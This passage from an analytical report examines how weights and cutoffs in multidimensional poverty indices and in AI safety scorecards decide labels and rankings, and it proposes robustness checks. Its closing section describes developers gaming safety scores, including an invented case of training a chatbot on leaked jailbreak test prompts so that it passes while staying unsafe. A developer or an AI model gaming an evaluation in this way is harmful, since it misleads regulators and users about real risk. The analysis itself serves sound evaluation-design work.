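| C- and lower | 7 | 6 | 0.70 |
| C and lower | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |
| C+ and lower | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

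This choice affects Meta most. It has a D+ in three domains, so its score is 5/6 if a D+ counts as a shortfall and 2/6 if it does not. When only D- and F count, Meta falls short in current harms and existential safety, which makes it high risk at k = 1/3 but not at k = 1/2. The other five low scorers are high risk at both cutoffs.

If only D- and F count as shortfalls, the weights also decide whether xAI or Z.ai scores worse. Both fall short in risk assessment, existential safety and governance. xAI falls short in current harms as well, and Z.ai in safety frameworks. xAI therefore scores worse exactly when current harms has more weight than safety frameworks. With equal weights, both score 4/6. If the cutoff k were two-thirds, both would be high risk, but moving one percentage point of weight from safety frameworks to current harms would put Z.ai below the cutoff and keep xAI above it.

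Poverty figures can be just as sensitive to deprivation cutoffs. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (2026) counts 5.01 per cent of people as poor under its baseline definition. Six of the indicators measure access and use a distance as the cutoff. Halving all six distances raises the share to 13.17 per cent, and increasing them by half lowers it to 2.26 per cent.

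### What weights cannot change

One unit dominates another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. No set of weights can then give the dominant unit a lower weighted average than the other. By letter grade, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind dominates Meta. Among the nine companies, one dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs. The five exceptions are Meta against Z.ai, Meta against Alibaba Cloud, and xAI against each of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

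A company that dominates another can still be high risk, as the change in the weight of existential safety showed, but only if the company it dominates is too. If OpenAI's grades are at least as good as Google DeepMind's in every domain, OpenAI cannot have a shortfall that Google DeepMind lacks, so its deprivation score cannot be higher. Because the top four are ordered this way, changing the weights and cutoffs can change how many of them are high risk but cannot reverse their order.

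Even where there is no dominance, reversing the order may take extreme weights. Z.ai has a C- in current harms and Meta a D-, but Meta does better in four of the other domains and ties in existential safety. On the grade-point scale, Z.ai's average is higher only if

w(current harms) > 1.3 × w(risk assessment) + 1.0 × w(safety frameworks) + 1.3 × w(governance) + 0.3 × w(information sharing)

If the other five domains share the remaining weight equally, Z.ai passes Meta only when current harms has a weight above about 0.44. But existential safety does not appear in the formula, because both companies have an F in it. If all the remaining weight went to existential safety, any positive weight on current harms would put Z.ai ahead.

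Letter grades can also make one company look at least as good as another in every domain when its underlying scores are not. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ in risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first there, so OpenAI could overtake Anthropic overall if that domain had enough weight. Two C+ scores can differ by at most 0.4 points. Even with a lead that large, and with the other domains weighted equally, OpenAI would need risk assessment to count for about 57 per cent of the total. Alibaba Cloud's letters are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain, and better in governance, but the index scores Z.ai 0.01 points higher overall. Both have several F grades, each of which can stand for any score from 0 to almost 0.7.

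A similar contrast appears in the American survey that Alkire and Foster used. As k rises from one deprivation to four, M0 for Hispanic adults falls about twentyfold, from 0.303 to 0.014. At every value of k, though, Hispanic adults have the highest M0, followed by African Americans and then white adults.

### Why labels change in jumps

With fixed weights and a fixed k, a company's label depends only on the set of domains in which it falls short. Six domains allow 2⁶ = 64 sets, including the empty one. Any choice of weights and k divides these into sets that reach the cutoff and sets that don't. If two scorecards divide the 64 sets the same way, they give every company the same label, even if their weights differ.

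When a weight changes gradually, every score that includes it changes gradually too, but a label changes only when a score crosses the cutoff k. Units with the same shortfalls have the same score, so their labels change together. The number of high-risk companies went from six to nine in one step because three companies fell short only on existential safety.

The same reasoning limits how many cutoffs an analyst has to test. Alkire and Foster point out that only values of k equal to the sum of some set of weights need testing, because no classification can change between those values. With six equal weights, there are six such values.

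Raising the weight of living standards in the MPI from one-third to one-half changes the label of only 27 of the 1,024 possible combinations of deprivations. The 21 combinations with only four or five living standards deprivations, including household E's, become poor. The six combinations with only two health or education deprivations, including household F's, stop being poor. How many *people* change label depends on how common these combinations are.

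A smaller change may not affect who counts as poor. Suppose a typing error raised the MPI's weight for assets from 1/18 to 1/10, nearly doubling it. A household that is not poor scores at most 5/18, or 0.278, and the error would add 0.044, giving 0.322. This is still below the one-third cutoff, so no more households would count as poor. M0 would rise, however, because poor households without assets would have higher scores.

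The economist Sam Jones found the same pattern with survey data from Mozambique. Jones (2019), in *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification*, compares sets of weights that look quite different but identify exactly the same households as poor. Here are two of them:

| Deprivation | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate sanitation | 0.328 | 0.136 |
| Inadequate housing materials | 0.047 | 0.114 |
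| No means of transport | 0.459 | 0.409 |
| No telephone, radio or television | 0.068 | 0.148 |
| No fridge, iron or bed | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| **Overall cutoff** | 0.515 | 0.536 |
| **Share of households that are poor** | 49% | 49% |
| **M0** | 0.422 | 0.398 |

Sanitation has more than three times the weight of household goods in one column and less weight than household goods in the other. Under both sets of weights, a household is poor if it lacks transport and is also deprived in sanitation, communications or household goods. It is also poor if it is deprived in all four indicators other than transport. Jones calls these smallest sufficient combinations "minimal deprivation bundles" and argues that they describe a poverty definition better than its weights do, because each definition has only one list of them.

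That is a good argument about labels, but the weights still matter because M0 depends on them. In the North Macedonian study, giving all 13 indicators equal weight leaves the share of poor people at 5.01 per cent, but one of the ten most deprived municipalities, as measured by the MPI, drops out of the top ten. Moving weight between domains has much larger effects. The share of poor people is 2.59 per cent when the geographic domain has a weight of one-third and 9.49 per cent when it has two-thirds.

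The size of a jump depends on how many units have the combination that crosses the cutoff. In the slides for *Extending multidimensional poverty identification* (Jones, 2022), 12.5 per cent of households in Mozambique had inadequate sanitation and housing but none of the other three deprivations. Making this pair sufficient to count a household as poor would add at least 12.5 percentage points to the poverty rate at once. Only 0.6 per cent of households had inadequate housing and no transport but no other deprivation. With the first set of weights in the table, that pair's weights sum to 0.506, so lowering the cutoff from 0.515 to 0.50 would add only those households.

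Some sensible rules can't be expressed with weights and a single cutoff, k. Suppose an evaluator wants to call a model high risk if it has at least one dangerous capability, in biology or hacking, *and* at least one weak safeguard, against jailbreaks or theft of the model. The weights for biology and jailbreaks must add up to at least k, and so must the weights for hacking and theft, so all four must total at least 2k. But the two capabilities alone must total less than k, and so must the two weak safeguards alone, so all four must also total less than 2k, which is a contradiction.

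Jones shows the same problem with a poverty rule that requires one deprivation in housing and one in belongings. One solution is to use two counts and require both to reach their cutoffs. Another is to list the combinations that are bad enough, which is practical for four indicators but laborious for 37.

### How often one indicator decides the outcome

An indicator's influence on the label depends on the cutoff as well as its weight. The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf developed in 1965, measures this kind of influence in voting. It counts how often one voter's choice decides the result when every combination of the other votes is equally likely.

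*Voting power* illustrates the need for such an index with the early European Economic Community, where Luxembourg had a vote but no power to change a decision. A decision needed 12 votes. Luxembourg had one, West Germany had four, and every other country also had an even number. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the other countries' votes in favor added up to exactly 11, which was impossible because their total was always even.

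In a scorecard, each domain corresponds to a voter, and a shortfall corresponds to a vote for the high-risk label. In the version where existential safety has a weight of 1/3, the other five domains have 2/15 each, and the cutoff k is 1/3, a shortfall in existential safety is enough by itself to make a system high risk. Without that shortfall, a system needs shortfalls in at least three of the other domains, because two add up to only 4/15 and three add up to 6/15.

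We can find the power of existential safety by counting how often it decides the label across the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of shortfalls in the other five domains. It does so in 16 of them, when the other domains have no shortfall (1 combination), one (5) or two (10) and so do not reach the cutoff on their own.

Any other domain, such as governance, decides the label only if existential safety is acceptable and exactly two of the remaining four domains fall short. There are six ways to choose two domains from four, so governance decides in 6 of the 32 combinations.

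The table below shows the same calculation for other weights on existential safety, with the remaining weight always split equally. The last column uses the companies' actual grades and counts a D+ or lower as a shortfall.

| Weight of existential safety | Shortfalls that make a company high risk | Existential safety decides | Each other domain decides | High-risk companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
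| below 1/6 | any two of the other five | 0/32 | 8/32 | 6 |
| exactly 1/6 | any two of the six | 5/32 | 5/32 | 6 |
| between 1/6 and 1/3 | existential safety and one other, or any three others | 15/32 | 7/32 | 6 |
| 1/3 to 4/9 | existential safety alone, or any three others | 16/32 | 6/32 | 9 |
| above 4/9, up to 7/12 | existential safety alone, or any four others | 26/32 | 4/32 | 9 |
| above 7/12, up to 2/3 | existential safety alone, or all five others | 31/32 | 1/32 | 9 |
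| above 2/3 | existential safety alone | 32/32 | 0/32 | 9 |

At a weight of 0.16, existential safety, like Luxembourg, never decides the result. Together with one other shortfall it adds up to 0.328, just short of the cutoff, and any two other shortfalls reach the cutoff without it. At 0.17 it decides the result in 15 of the 32 combinations, and raising the weight further to 0.33 does not increase that number. Six of the nine companies are high risk at every weight from 0 to 0.33, so testing only these companies would suggest that the weight makes no difference. But a new company with shortfalls in only governance and existential safety would be high risk at 0.17 and not at 0.16.

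The rule is this fragile around equal weights because any two shortfalls then add up to exactly one-third, the value of k. A scorecard maker can avoid such ties by setting k between the possible scores. With k at 0.30, equal weights still require two shortfalls, and the rule stays the same for any weight on existential safety from 0.125 to 0.25. But a shortfall in existential safety alone then makes a system high risk once its weight reaches 0.30, instead of one-third.

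Jones also applies the Banzhaf index to poverty measures, but counts only the minimal bundles in which an indicator appears. In an MPI-like index for Mozambique, this gives each housing indicator a higher influence score than each asset indicator (0.120 against 0.108), despite its lower weight (0.083 against 0.111). The reversal comes from the counting method, since in the full count an indicator can never be decisive less often than one with a smaller weight. Jones also reports the Shapley value, another measure of voting power, which is higher for assets (0.093) than for housing (0.086).

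For a high-risk label, counting only minimal bundles could seriously mislead. When existential safety has a weight of 1/3, the minimal bundles are existential safety alone and the ten possible trios of other domains. Existential safety appears in one bundle and each other domain in six, so this method would rank existential safety as the least influential domain, even though it is the only one that can make a company high risk by itself.

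The full Banzhaf count does not show how many real companies a change in weight would relabel, because companies are not spread evenly over the possible combinations. When the weight of existential safety goes from 0.30 to 1/3, its Banzhaf index rises from 15/32 to 16/32, but a third of the companies change label. At a weight of 1/3, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each escape the high-risk label by raising their existential safety grade to a C-. No company could escape it by improving in any other single domain.

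## How well rankings and labels survive other weights

In the AI Safety Index, raising one domain's weight from 0.30 to one-third increases the number of high-risk companies from six to nine. How often a small change in weight changes the labels or rankings depends on the data. Economists have tested for this in household surveys from about a hundred countries, and other researchers have run similar tests on AI capability benchmarks and on a ranking of how countries govern AI. Only the poverty tests measure changes in labels as well as rankings.

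### Regions and countries

Alkire and Nogales Carvajal (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, recalculated the global MPI with 231 sets of weights. These are all the ways of dividing 100 per cent among health, education and living standards in steps of five points, including those that drop a dimension. They count a set as plausible if it gives every dimension between 25 and 50 per cent, which 21 sets do. They also tried ten overall cutoffs, from the union rule to the intersection rule, and removed each living standards indicator in turn. The paper is an early draft that covers only the headcount ratio, H, and gives most results country by country, with no overall average.

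The test compares pairs of regions within the same country, using 1,226 regions in 98 countries. In each pair, poverty is significantly higher in one region, significantly higher in the other, or not significantly different. A comparison holds if the alternative weights give the same result as the MPI's own weights.

With plausible weights, most comparisons between regions hold. The share that holds is mostly 95 per cent or more in Algeria, India, Mozambique and Senegal, and at least 85 per cent in Bangladesh, Ghana and Niger. In Thailand it drops to about 65 per cent for some weights, but Thailand has only five regions, so each of its ten pairs accounts for 10 percentage points. With very unequal weights, the share falls to about 35 per cent in some countries.

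The share of comparisons that hold also depends on the overall cutoff, k. When k is between one-fifth and one-half, more than 70 per cent of comparisons hold in most countries. Under the union rule, at most 75 per cent hold in three-quarters of the countries. The union rule counts more than 90 per cent of people as poor in over half of the regions, which leaves little difference between regions.

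In their 2020 working paper on the revised MPI, Alkire and colleagues compared 104 countries in 5,356 pairs and found a significant difference in M0 for 5,072 of them. They then gave each dimension in turn half of the total weight and the other two a quarter each. Of the 5,072 orderings, 4,553 (90 per cent) stayed the same under all three sets of weights. When they instead varied the poverty cutoff, k, between one-fifth and one-half, 94 per cent stayed the same. In the article published in 2022, they also conclude that the order of countries is robust to a range of plausible alternatives.

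These percentages partly reflect how different the countries are. About 90 per cent of people are poor in Niger and less than 1 per cent in Thailand, and no reasonable weights would reverse their order. Among the 14 countries of Europe and Central Asia, which all have little poverty, only 77 per cent of the significant orderings survive the changes of weight and only 67 per cent survive the changes of k. An AI scorecard that compares a few close competitors is more like a ranking of this group than a ranking of the whole developing world.

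### Who counts as poor

Neither test shows whether the same people stay poor. For that, Alkire and Nogales Carvajal use the Jaccard coefficient, which measures the overlap between two groups:

J = (number of people poor under both sets of weights) / (number poor under at least one)

J is 1 if both sets of weights pick out exactly the same people and 0 if they pick out entirely different people. It is 0 for households E and F in the previous section, which swapped labels while the headcount stayed the same.

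A moderate J can also hide many changes in who is labelled poor. If the headcount does not change and J is 0.70, about 82 of every 100 poor people are still labelled poor under the new weights, and the other 18 are replaced by people who were not labelled poor before.

Alkire and Nogales Carvajal find that plausible weights give an overlap of at least 0.65 in most countries, and often more than 0.85. However, about one in ten combinations of country and weights has an overlap of 0.55 or less, and these come from 46 of the 101 countries in this part of the study. If the overlap is 0.55 and the headcount is unchanged, 29 of every 100 poor people lose the label. Even with plausible weights, the overlap often falls considerably while the headcount hardly changes.

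The overlap depends heavily on how common poverty is. In Niger it stays around 0.95 because nearly everybody is poor under any weights. In Algeria and Thailand, where about 2 per cent and less than 1 per cent of people are poor, very unequal weights reduce the overlap to between 0.05 and 0.15, so they classify almost entirely different households as poor. A high-risk label meant for a small minority of AI systems could be just as sensitive to the choice of weights.

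Overlap can fall because a group grows, even if few members leave it. In India, J falls to 0.70 when living standards have 45 per cent of the weight, mostly because more households are counted as poor and few stop being counted. Similarly, J is 6/9, or 0.67, for the nine AI companies above, although no company left the high-risk group. Whether the extra Indian households ought to count as poor is a question about values, and J only measures how many people the answer affects.

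Dropping an indicator can matter as much as changing the weights. When Alkire and Nogales Carvajal removed one living standards indicator and divided its weight among the other five, the overlap often fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, though many headcounts again changed little. Removing cooking fuel, housing or sanitation had the largest effects. Each has a weight of only 1/18, so removing a health or education indicator would probably have a larger effect. These results suggest that the list of indicators deserves as much attention as the weights, which critics of the MPI have mostly argued about.

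### Comparisons that hold for every weight

Testing some sets of weights doesn't show what would happen with others. Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky (2020) consider the usual selections arbitrary. In *On the robustness of multidimensional counting poverty orderings*, they offer a test that covers all weights and all values of the cutoff k at once.

The test sorts people by their exact combination of deprivations. With two indicators, only four definitions of who is poor are possible, whatever the weights. Suppose that in region A, 10 per cent of people lack only schooling, 5 per cent lack only safe water and 10 per cent lack both. In region B, the figures are 8, 12 and 15 per cent.

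| Who counts as poor | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| only people who lack both | 10% | 15% |
| everyone who lacks schooling | 20% | 23% |
| everyone who lacks safe water | 15% | 27% |
| everyone who lacks either | 25% | 35% |

Region A has less poverty under all four definitions, so no choice of weights or k can reverse the order, even though more people in A lack only schooling. If 11 per cent of people in B lacked both instead of 15 per cent, then 19 per cent of B would lack schooling, compared with 20 per cent of A. B would then rank as less poor under any weights and k that count a person as poor for lacking schooling alone but not for lacking water alone.

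The number of definitions to check rises from 4 with two indicators to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. Some of the 166, including the previous section's rule that requires both a dangerous capability and a weak safeguard, do not correspond to any set of weights. With four or more indicators, the test is therefore slightly stricter than necessary, because a comparison can fail it and still hold for every weighted count.

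If A is ranked as less poor than B but has a higher rate in any single indicator, the ranking cannot hold for all weights, because someone could put nearly all the weight on that indicator. It also cannot hold for all weights if more people in A have every deprivation. These two checks quickly rule out many comparisons.

Azpitarte and colleagues applied the test to Australia, using income poverty, lack of savings and other assets, and financial hardship. Poverty fell between 2002 and 2006 for every choice of weights and k. By 2010 the rates of all three deprivations were below their 2002 levels, but the 0.3 percentage point drop in income poverty was within the margin of error. If nearly all the weight is on income, we cannot conclude from the survey that poverty fell between 2002 and 2010, so that comparison fails the test.

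A study of Peru compared 25 regions on education, housing conditions, access to services, and the number of dependants per working-age adult. In 71 of the 300 pairs of regions, one region was less poor than the other under equal weights, for every value of the poverty cutoff k and for a broad class of poverty measures. When the weights could vary as well, this was true of only three pairs. Lima was the less poor region in 13 of the 71 pairs and in two of the three.

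This result and the finding that 90 per cent of country orderings survive come from very different tests, so they do not necessarily conflict. The Peruvian comparisons had to hold even with 99 per cent of the weight on the number of dependants, which hardly anybody would defend. They also had to be statistically significant under every definition of poverty, which is difficult with small regional samples. A comparison that passes such a test cannot be disputed because of its weights, but one that fails may still hold for all the weights that anyone would seriously propose. Alkire and Nogales Carvajal argue that there is no theoretical reason to expect a measure to be insensitive to every possible weight.

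Azpitarte and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Yalonetzky (2014). It allows for changes in both the deprivation cutoffs and the weights, but works only for the union and intersection rules. Their own test takes the deprivation cutoffs as given, so an analyst who changes a cutoff has to run it again.

### Weights within agreed limits

People who cannot agree on exact weights may still agree on a minimum and a maximum for each. They can then check which comparisons hold for all weights in that range. For weighted averages, they only need to check the corners of the range, where as many weights as possible are at a limit. The gap between two averages changes in a straight line as weight moves from one item to another, so its largest and smallest values are always at corners.

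The plausible range of weights for the MPI has three corners, each with one dimension at 50 per cent and the other two at 25. A household that has the same label, poor or not poor, at all three corners keeps that label throughout the range. But a country with a higher headcount than another at all three corners may not have a higher one throughout the range, because different households can cross the cutoff at different points between the corners.

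The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which averages six safety tests, illustrates this for AI models. The calculation is this report's own and not a finding of the center. The MPI's plausible range for a weight runs from three-quarters to one and a half times an equal share, which for six tests is 12.5 to 25 per cent. This range has 15 corners, each giving two tests 25 per cent of the weight and the other four 12.5 per cent. The table uses the May 2026 scores of the seven models that have results for all six tests. Lower scores are safer.

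| Model | Average with equal weights | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 38.7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 36.0 | 48.7 | 2–3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 2–4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 3–4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 51.9 | 64.2 | 5–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 52.5 | 69.0 | 5–6 |
| Mistral Large | 69.3 | 61.7 | 75.8 | 7 |

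Of the 21 pairs of models, 18 keep their order throughout the range of weights. The exceptions are GPT-5.5 with Grok 4.3, Grok 4.3 with GLM 5.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For instance, Grok 4.3 overtakes GPT-5.5 when virology and harmful acts in adventure games each have a weight of 25 per cent. Two models can have overlapping score ranges and still never change places, because the same weights often raise both scores. The ranges of GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlap by more than ten points, but GLM 5.1 is always ahead.

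If any weights are allowed, only three pairwise orderings always hold: GPT-5.5 ranks above DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both rank above Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.7 does not always rank above even Mistral Large, because Mistral Large did slightly less harm in the adventure games. Within the agreed limits on the weights, however, Claude always ranks first. The ranking of the same seven models can therefore look very stable or very unstable, depending on which weights the test allows.

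### Capability leaderboards

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested different weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks 4,576 language models by their average score on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, so they measure capability rather than safety.

Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights and recorded how often a different model came first. They repeated this with weights at varying distances from equality. In the table, the distance is the standard deviation of a weight, calculated from the setting they used for each draw.

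| Usual distance of each weight from one-sixth | How often the leader changes |
|---|---|
| about 5 percentage points | 12% |
| about 7 percentage points | 19% |
| about 14 percentage points (every set of weights equally likely) | 38% |
| about 29 percentage points | 63% |

In the 38 per cent version, 23 models came first at least once. The model that leads with equal weights ranks 441st in mathematics.

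Keeping the same leader is a strict test on such a crowded leaderboard, where several models may be almost tied at the top. The result does not carry over to a scorecard with nine companies, but it shows that a figure such as "the leader changes 38 per cent of the time" means little unless readers also know how widely the weights were varied, since the same leaderboard can yield 12 or 63 per cent.

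A summary figure for a whole ranking can hide large changes in individual positions. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.946 with the old one. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 97 per cent of pairs kept their order. Even so, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

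They also prove that if two tests have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Among 188 well-known models, the mathematics benchmark and a benchmark of multistep reasoning had a correlation of -0.64, so the limit was 0.42. A single ranking of those models would be a poor guide to at least one of the two skills. Among all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5 and the limit about 0.87, so whether the tests conflicted depended on which models were compared.

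### A ranking of countries' AI governance

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) assesses governments, not AI systems. The 2026 edition ranks 135 countries on 38 indicators, grouped into three pillars. Government policy has a weight of 0.6, enabling conditions (such as the rule of law and cybersecurity) 0.3, and the involvement of civil society 0.1. The weights go back to the first edition, for which members of the core team divided 100 points. Civil society has a low weight partly because data on it vary so much between countries.

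Equal weights would more than triple the influence of civil society and nearly halve that of policy. Suppose country X scores 80 for policy, 20 for civil society and 50 for enabling conditions, and country Y scores 55, 70 and 60. X leads 65 to 58 with the index's weights, but Y leads 62 to 50 with equal weights.

An audit of the index recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Of these, 42 combined one of seven methods of putting the indicators on a common scale, one of three sets of weights (the index's own, equal or random) and one of two kinds of average. The other five used only ranks. In the versions with the simplest scaling methods, about a third of the countries moved more than ten places. Equal weights changed the ranking more than random weights did, because the random weights were closer to the index's own.

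Using a geometric average instead of an ordinary one produced the largest departures from the published ranks, especially in combination with equal weights. A geometric average penalises a country that does well on one pillar and badly on another. The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50, but their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 30. The departures were the largest even though the audit softened this penalty by adding 50 to each score before averaging and subtracting 50 from the result, which would give about 42 in this example.

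Adeleke and colleagues publish a range of ranks for every country, and most makers of AI scorecards could do the same without much difficulty. Norway is first and South Sudan last across their entire ranges, but the ranges for countries in the middle can be very wide. China ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. A reader who saw only the ranks would think China was well ahead of South Africa, although the two ranges overlap.

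The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges. They come from only 15 of the 47 versions, drop each country's best and worst result, and leave out every version that uses a geometric average. Adeleke and colleagues defend excluding geometric averages because the index uses ordinary ones. But the published ranges then depend on the assumption that good policies should make up for a weak civil society, which is one of the main things a critic might dispute.

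Single indicators affected the ranks much less than the weights did. The share of low-carbon energy had the largest effect. When the audit left it out, countries moved a combined total of 34 places, or about a quarter of a place per country. With 38 indicators, each one has little effect on the ranks. The MPI has only ten, and its test measured changes in who counts as poor, which can occur even when ranks stay the same.

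### Voting instead of weighting

A scorecard maker can avoid weighted averages by comparing models in pairs and counting one as better than the other if it ranks higher on more tests. This method needs no common scale, so the arbitrary spacing between grades no longer matters. It still involves weights of a kind, because each test counts once and anything measured by two tests therefore counts twice.

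Voting can also produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three older language models on a test of formal logic, ranked by accuracy, speed and the brevity of their answers. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model loses to another on two of the three criteria, so there is no winner.

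Averaging the ranks always produces an order, but the order of two models can depend on a third. In one example, when 15 models are compared on world history, Claude 3 Opus ranks above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2 to the comparison moves GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's results have changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. With three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions:

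- If every voter prefers A to B, then A ranks above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Zhang and Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to AI benchmarks in 2024 and described a trade-off between the diversity of a set of tests and the stability of its ranking. Gordienko and colleagues reply that the theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real tests produce only some of them. They prove that majority voting meets Arrow's conditions when the rankings are structured in certain ways.

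One such structure exists when the models can be lined up so that each test ranks them lower the further they are from its top model. On questions about human ageing, a newer version of GPT-4 ranks first for accuracy, GPT-3.5 for speed and an older version of GPT-4 for brevity. These rankings fit the pattern if the older GPT-4 is placed between the other two. Majority voting among the tests then produces a consistent order with the older GPT-4 first, because it beats each of the others on two of the three tests.

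They tested how common this is using 57 subjects from a general knowledge benchmark and 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94 per cent of the resulting cases, against 67 per cent for random rankings. Much of this agreement comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and 81 per cent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

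These experiments concern accuracy and efficiency. A safety scorecard that combines jailbreaks, privacy and help with dangerous viruses is more like the mixed metrics than like three versions of accuracy, so its maker should check for circles before relying on a vote. If there is a circle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If none does, they recommend publishing a shortlist of the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

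Weighted averages of scores use the size of each difference as well as the order, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them. If the scales are fixed, adding a new model does not change the order of two existing ones. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* scales some of its indicators from the lowest-scoring country to the highest, so a new country at either extreme could affect how the others compare. A label with fixed cutoffs avoids this problem because it depends only on a system's own results. Voting cannot produce such a label, since a model that beats all its rivals may still be unsafe.

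### Testing labels as well as ranks

A publisher that tests only its ranking can miss a change in the labels. Suppose a regulator labels a model high risk if its average on the six tests of the Risk Index is 50 or more. With equal weights, Grok 4.3 scores 47.1 and is not high risk. If agent attacks and deception each have 25 per cent of the weight and the other tests 12.5 per cent each, it scores 53.3 and is high risk. The order of all seven models is the same in both cases, so a rank test would find no change. Ranks can also change while labels stay the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro can change places, but both are high risk at every permitted weight.

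Labels can also change with the test conditions, even when weights have no effect. Baweja (2026), in *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, simulated seven designs for satellite navigation and timing systems. Each design got a level from 0 to 4 according to its weakest category, so changing the weights could not affect the level. The most robust design still got a 2 or 3 depending on the attack, and a 0 when there was no attack, because the test then gave no evidence that it could recover from one. This is a small simulation by one company, but the same could happen to an AI model whose label depends on which jailbreaks an evaluator tries.

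A publisher could test its labels in six steps:

1. Before scoring anyone, publish a lowest and a highest defensible value for each weight, for each deprivation cutoff and for k, with reasons.
2. Work out the lowest and highest deprivation score that each system could have within those limits. The lowest combines the most lenient deprivation cutoffs with the most favourable weights, and the highest combines the strictest cutoffs with the least favourable weights. Only the corners of the range of weights need checking.
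3. Sort the systems into three groups. A system is high risk on any view if its lowest score reaches the highest k. It is not high risk on any view if its highest score stays below the lowest k. The label of every other system depends on the choices.
4. Repeat the calculation without each indicator in turn, with overlapping tests merged, and with results from other test conditions. Allow for measurement error where a result is close to a deprivation cutoff.
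5. Publish the possible ranks of each system, the names of those whose label can change, and the lowest Jaccard coefficient between the original high-risk group and any alternative one.
6. Examine the systems in the undecided group individually before attaching any legal duty to the label, and publish the reasons for each decision.

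## How fixed-weight scores can be gamed

When a scorecard's maker publishes its weights and cutoffs, critics can recalculate the results, and the companies being scored can work out the easiest way to get a better grade. Some of the changes these companies make improve safety. Others are gaming, which means raising a score without reducing the harm it stands for. Companies have more incentive to game a score when more of their sales, reputation or legal duties depend on it.

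### What an average rewards and what a cutoff rewards

Suppose a score is a weighted average in which indicator j has weight wⱼ and raising it by one point costs pⱼ dollars. Each dollar spent on that indicator raises the score by wⱼ/pⱼ. A company that wants the highest score would spend on the indicator with the largest ratio until that indicator reaches its maximum or its price rises, and then move to the one with the next largest.

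In a count with a cutoff, improving an indicator changes the score only if the indicator reaches its minimum. To fall below an overall cutoff of k, a company with a deprivation score of c has to remove shortfalls whose weights add up to more than c − k. Its best plan is to fix the cheapest set of shortfalls that meets this condition, and any further improvement would not change its classification.

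The invented example below has four tests, each scored from 0 to 100 with a minimum of 70. The overall cutoff is 0.4.

| Test | Weight | Score | Price of one point | Gain in the average per $1,000 | Price of reaching 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.3 | 40 | $3,000 | 0.10 | $90,000 |
| Refusing to help with dangerous viruses | 0.3 | 66 | $5,000 | 0.06 | $20,000 |
| Protecting personal data | 0.2 | 55 | $1,000 | 0.20 | $15,000 |
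| Factual accuracy | 0.2 | 80 | $500 | 0.40 | already above |

The chatbot has an average of 58.8 and a deprivation score of 0.8, so it is high risk. Its developer has $35,000 to spend.

If buyers look at the average, the developer should spend $10,000 on raising factual accuracy to 100 and the other $25,000 on personal data. The average rises by 9 points to 67.8. The chatbot still falls short on jailbreaks and viruses, so its deprivation score is 0.6 and it would be high risk.

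If a regulator looks at the label, the developer does best to spend $20,000 on viruses and $15,000 on personal data. This lowers the deprivation score to 0.3, which removes the label, but raises the average by only 4.2 points.

Neither plan spends anything on jailbreaks, the chatbot's worst result. Under the cutoff rule, the developer could spend $87,000 raising the jailbreak score from 40 to 69 and get no credit, while the next $3,000 would remove the shortfall. The developer could also let factual accuracy slip from 80 to 70 without penalty. Canada's mitigation discount, which depends on a single point, creates the same kind of incentive.

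Now suppose the prompts in the jailbreak test leak, and the developer can pass the test for $10,000 by training the chatbot on them. The cheapest plan is then to cheat on the jailbreak test and fix the personal data problem, for a total of $25,000. The chatbot is as easy to jailbreak as before, and the developer no longer has a reason to fix the virus problem.

### Why M0 gives credit where the headcount does not

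An official judged on the headcount ratio, H, gains only by moving people across the poverty cutoff. With one electricity connection to give, the official would do best to choose a household with a deprivation score of exactly 6/18, which would stop being poor, over one of the same size at 13/18, which would stay poor. Either connection would lower the adjusted headcount ratio, M0, but the first would lower it six times as much because censoring sets the score of a household that is no longer poor to zero. An official judged on M0 still has a reason to favour people near the cutoff, but also gains by helping those who would stay poor.

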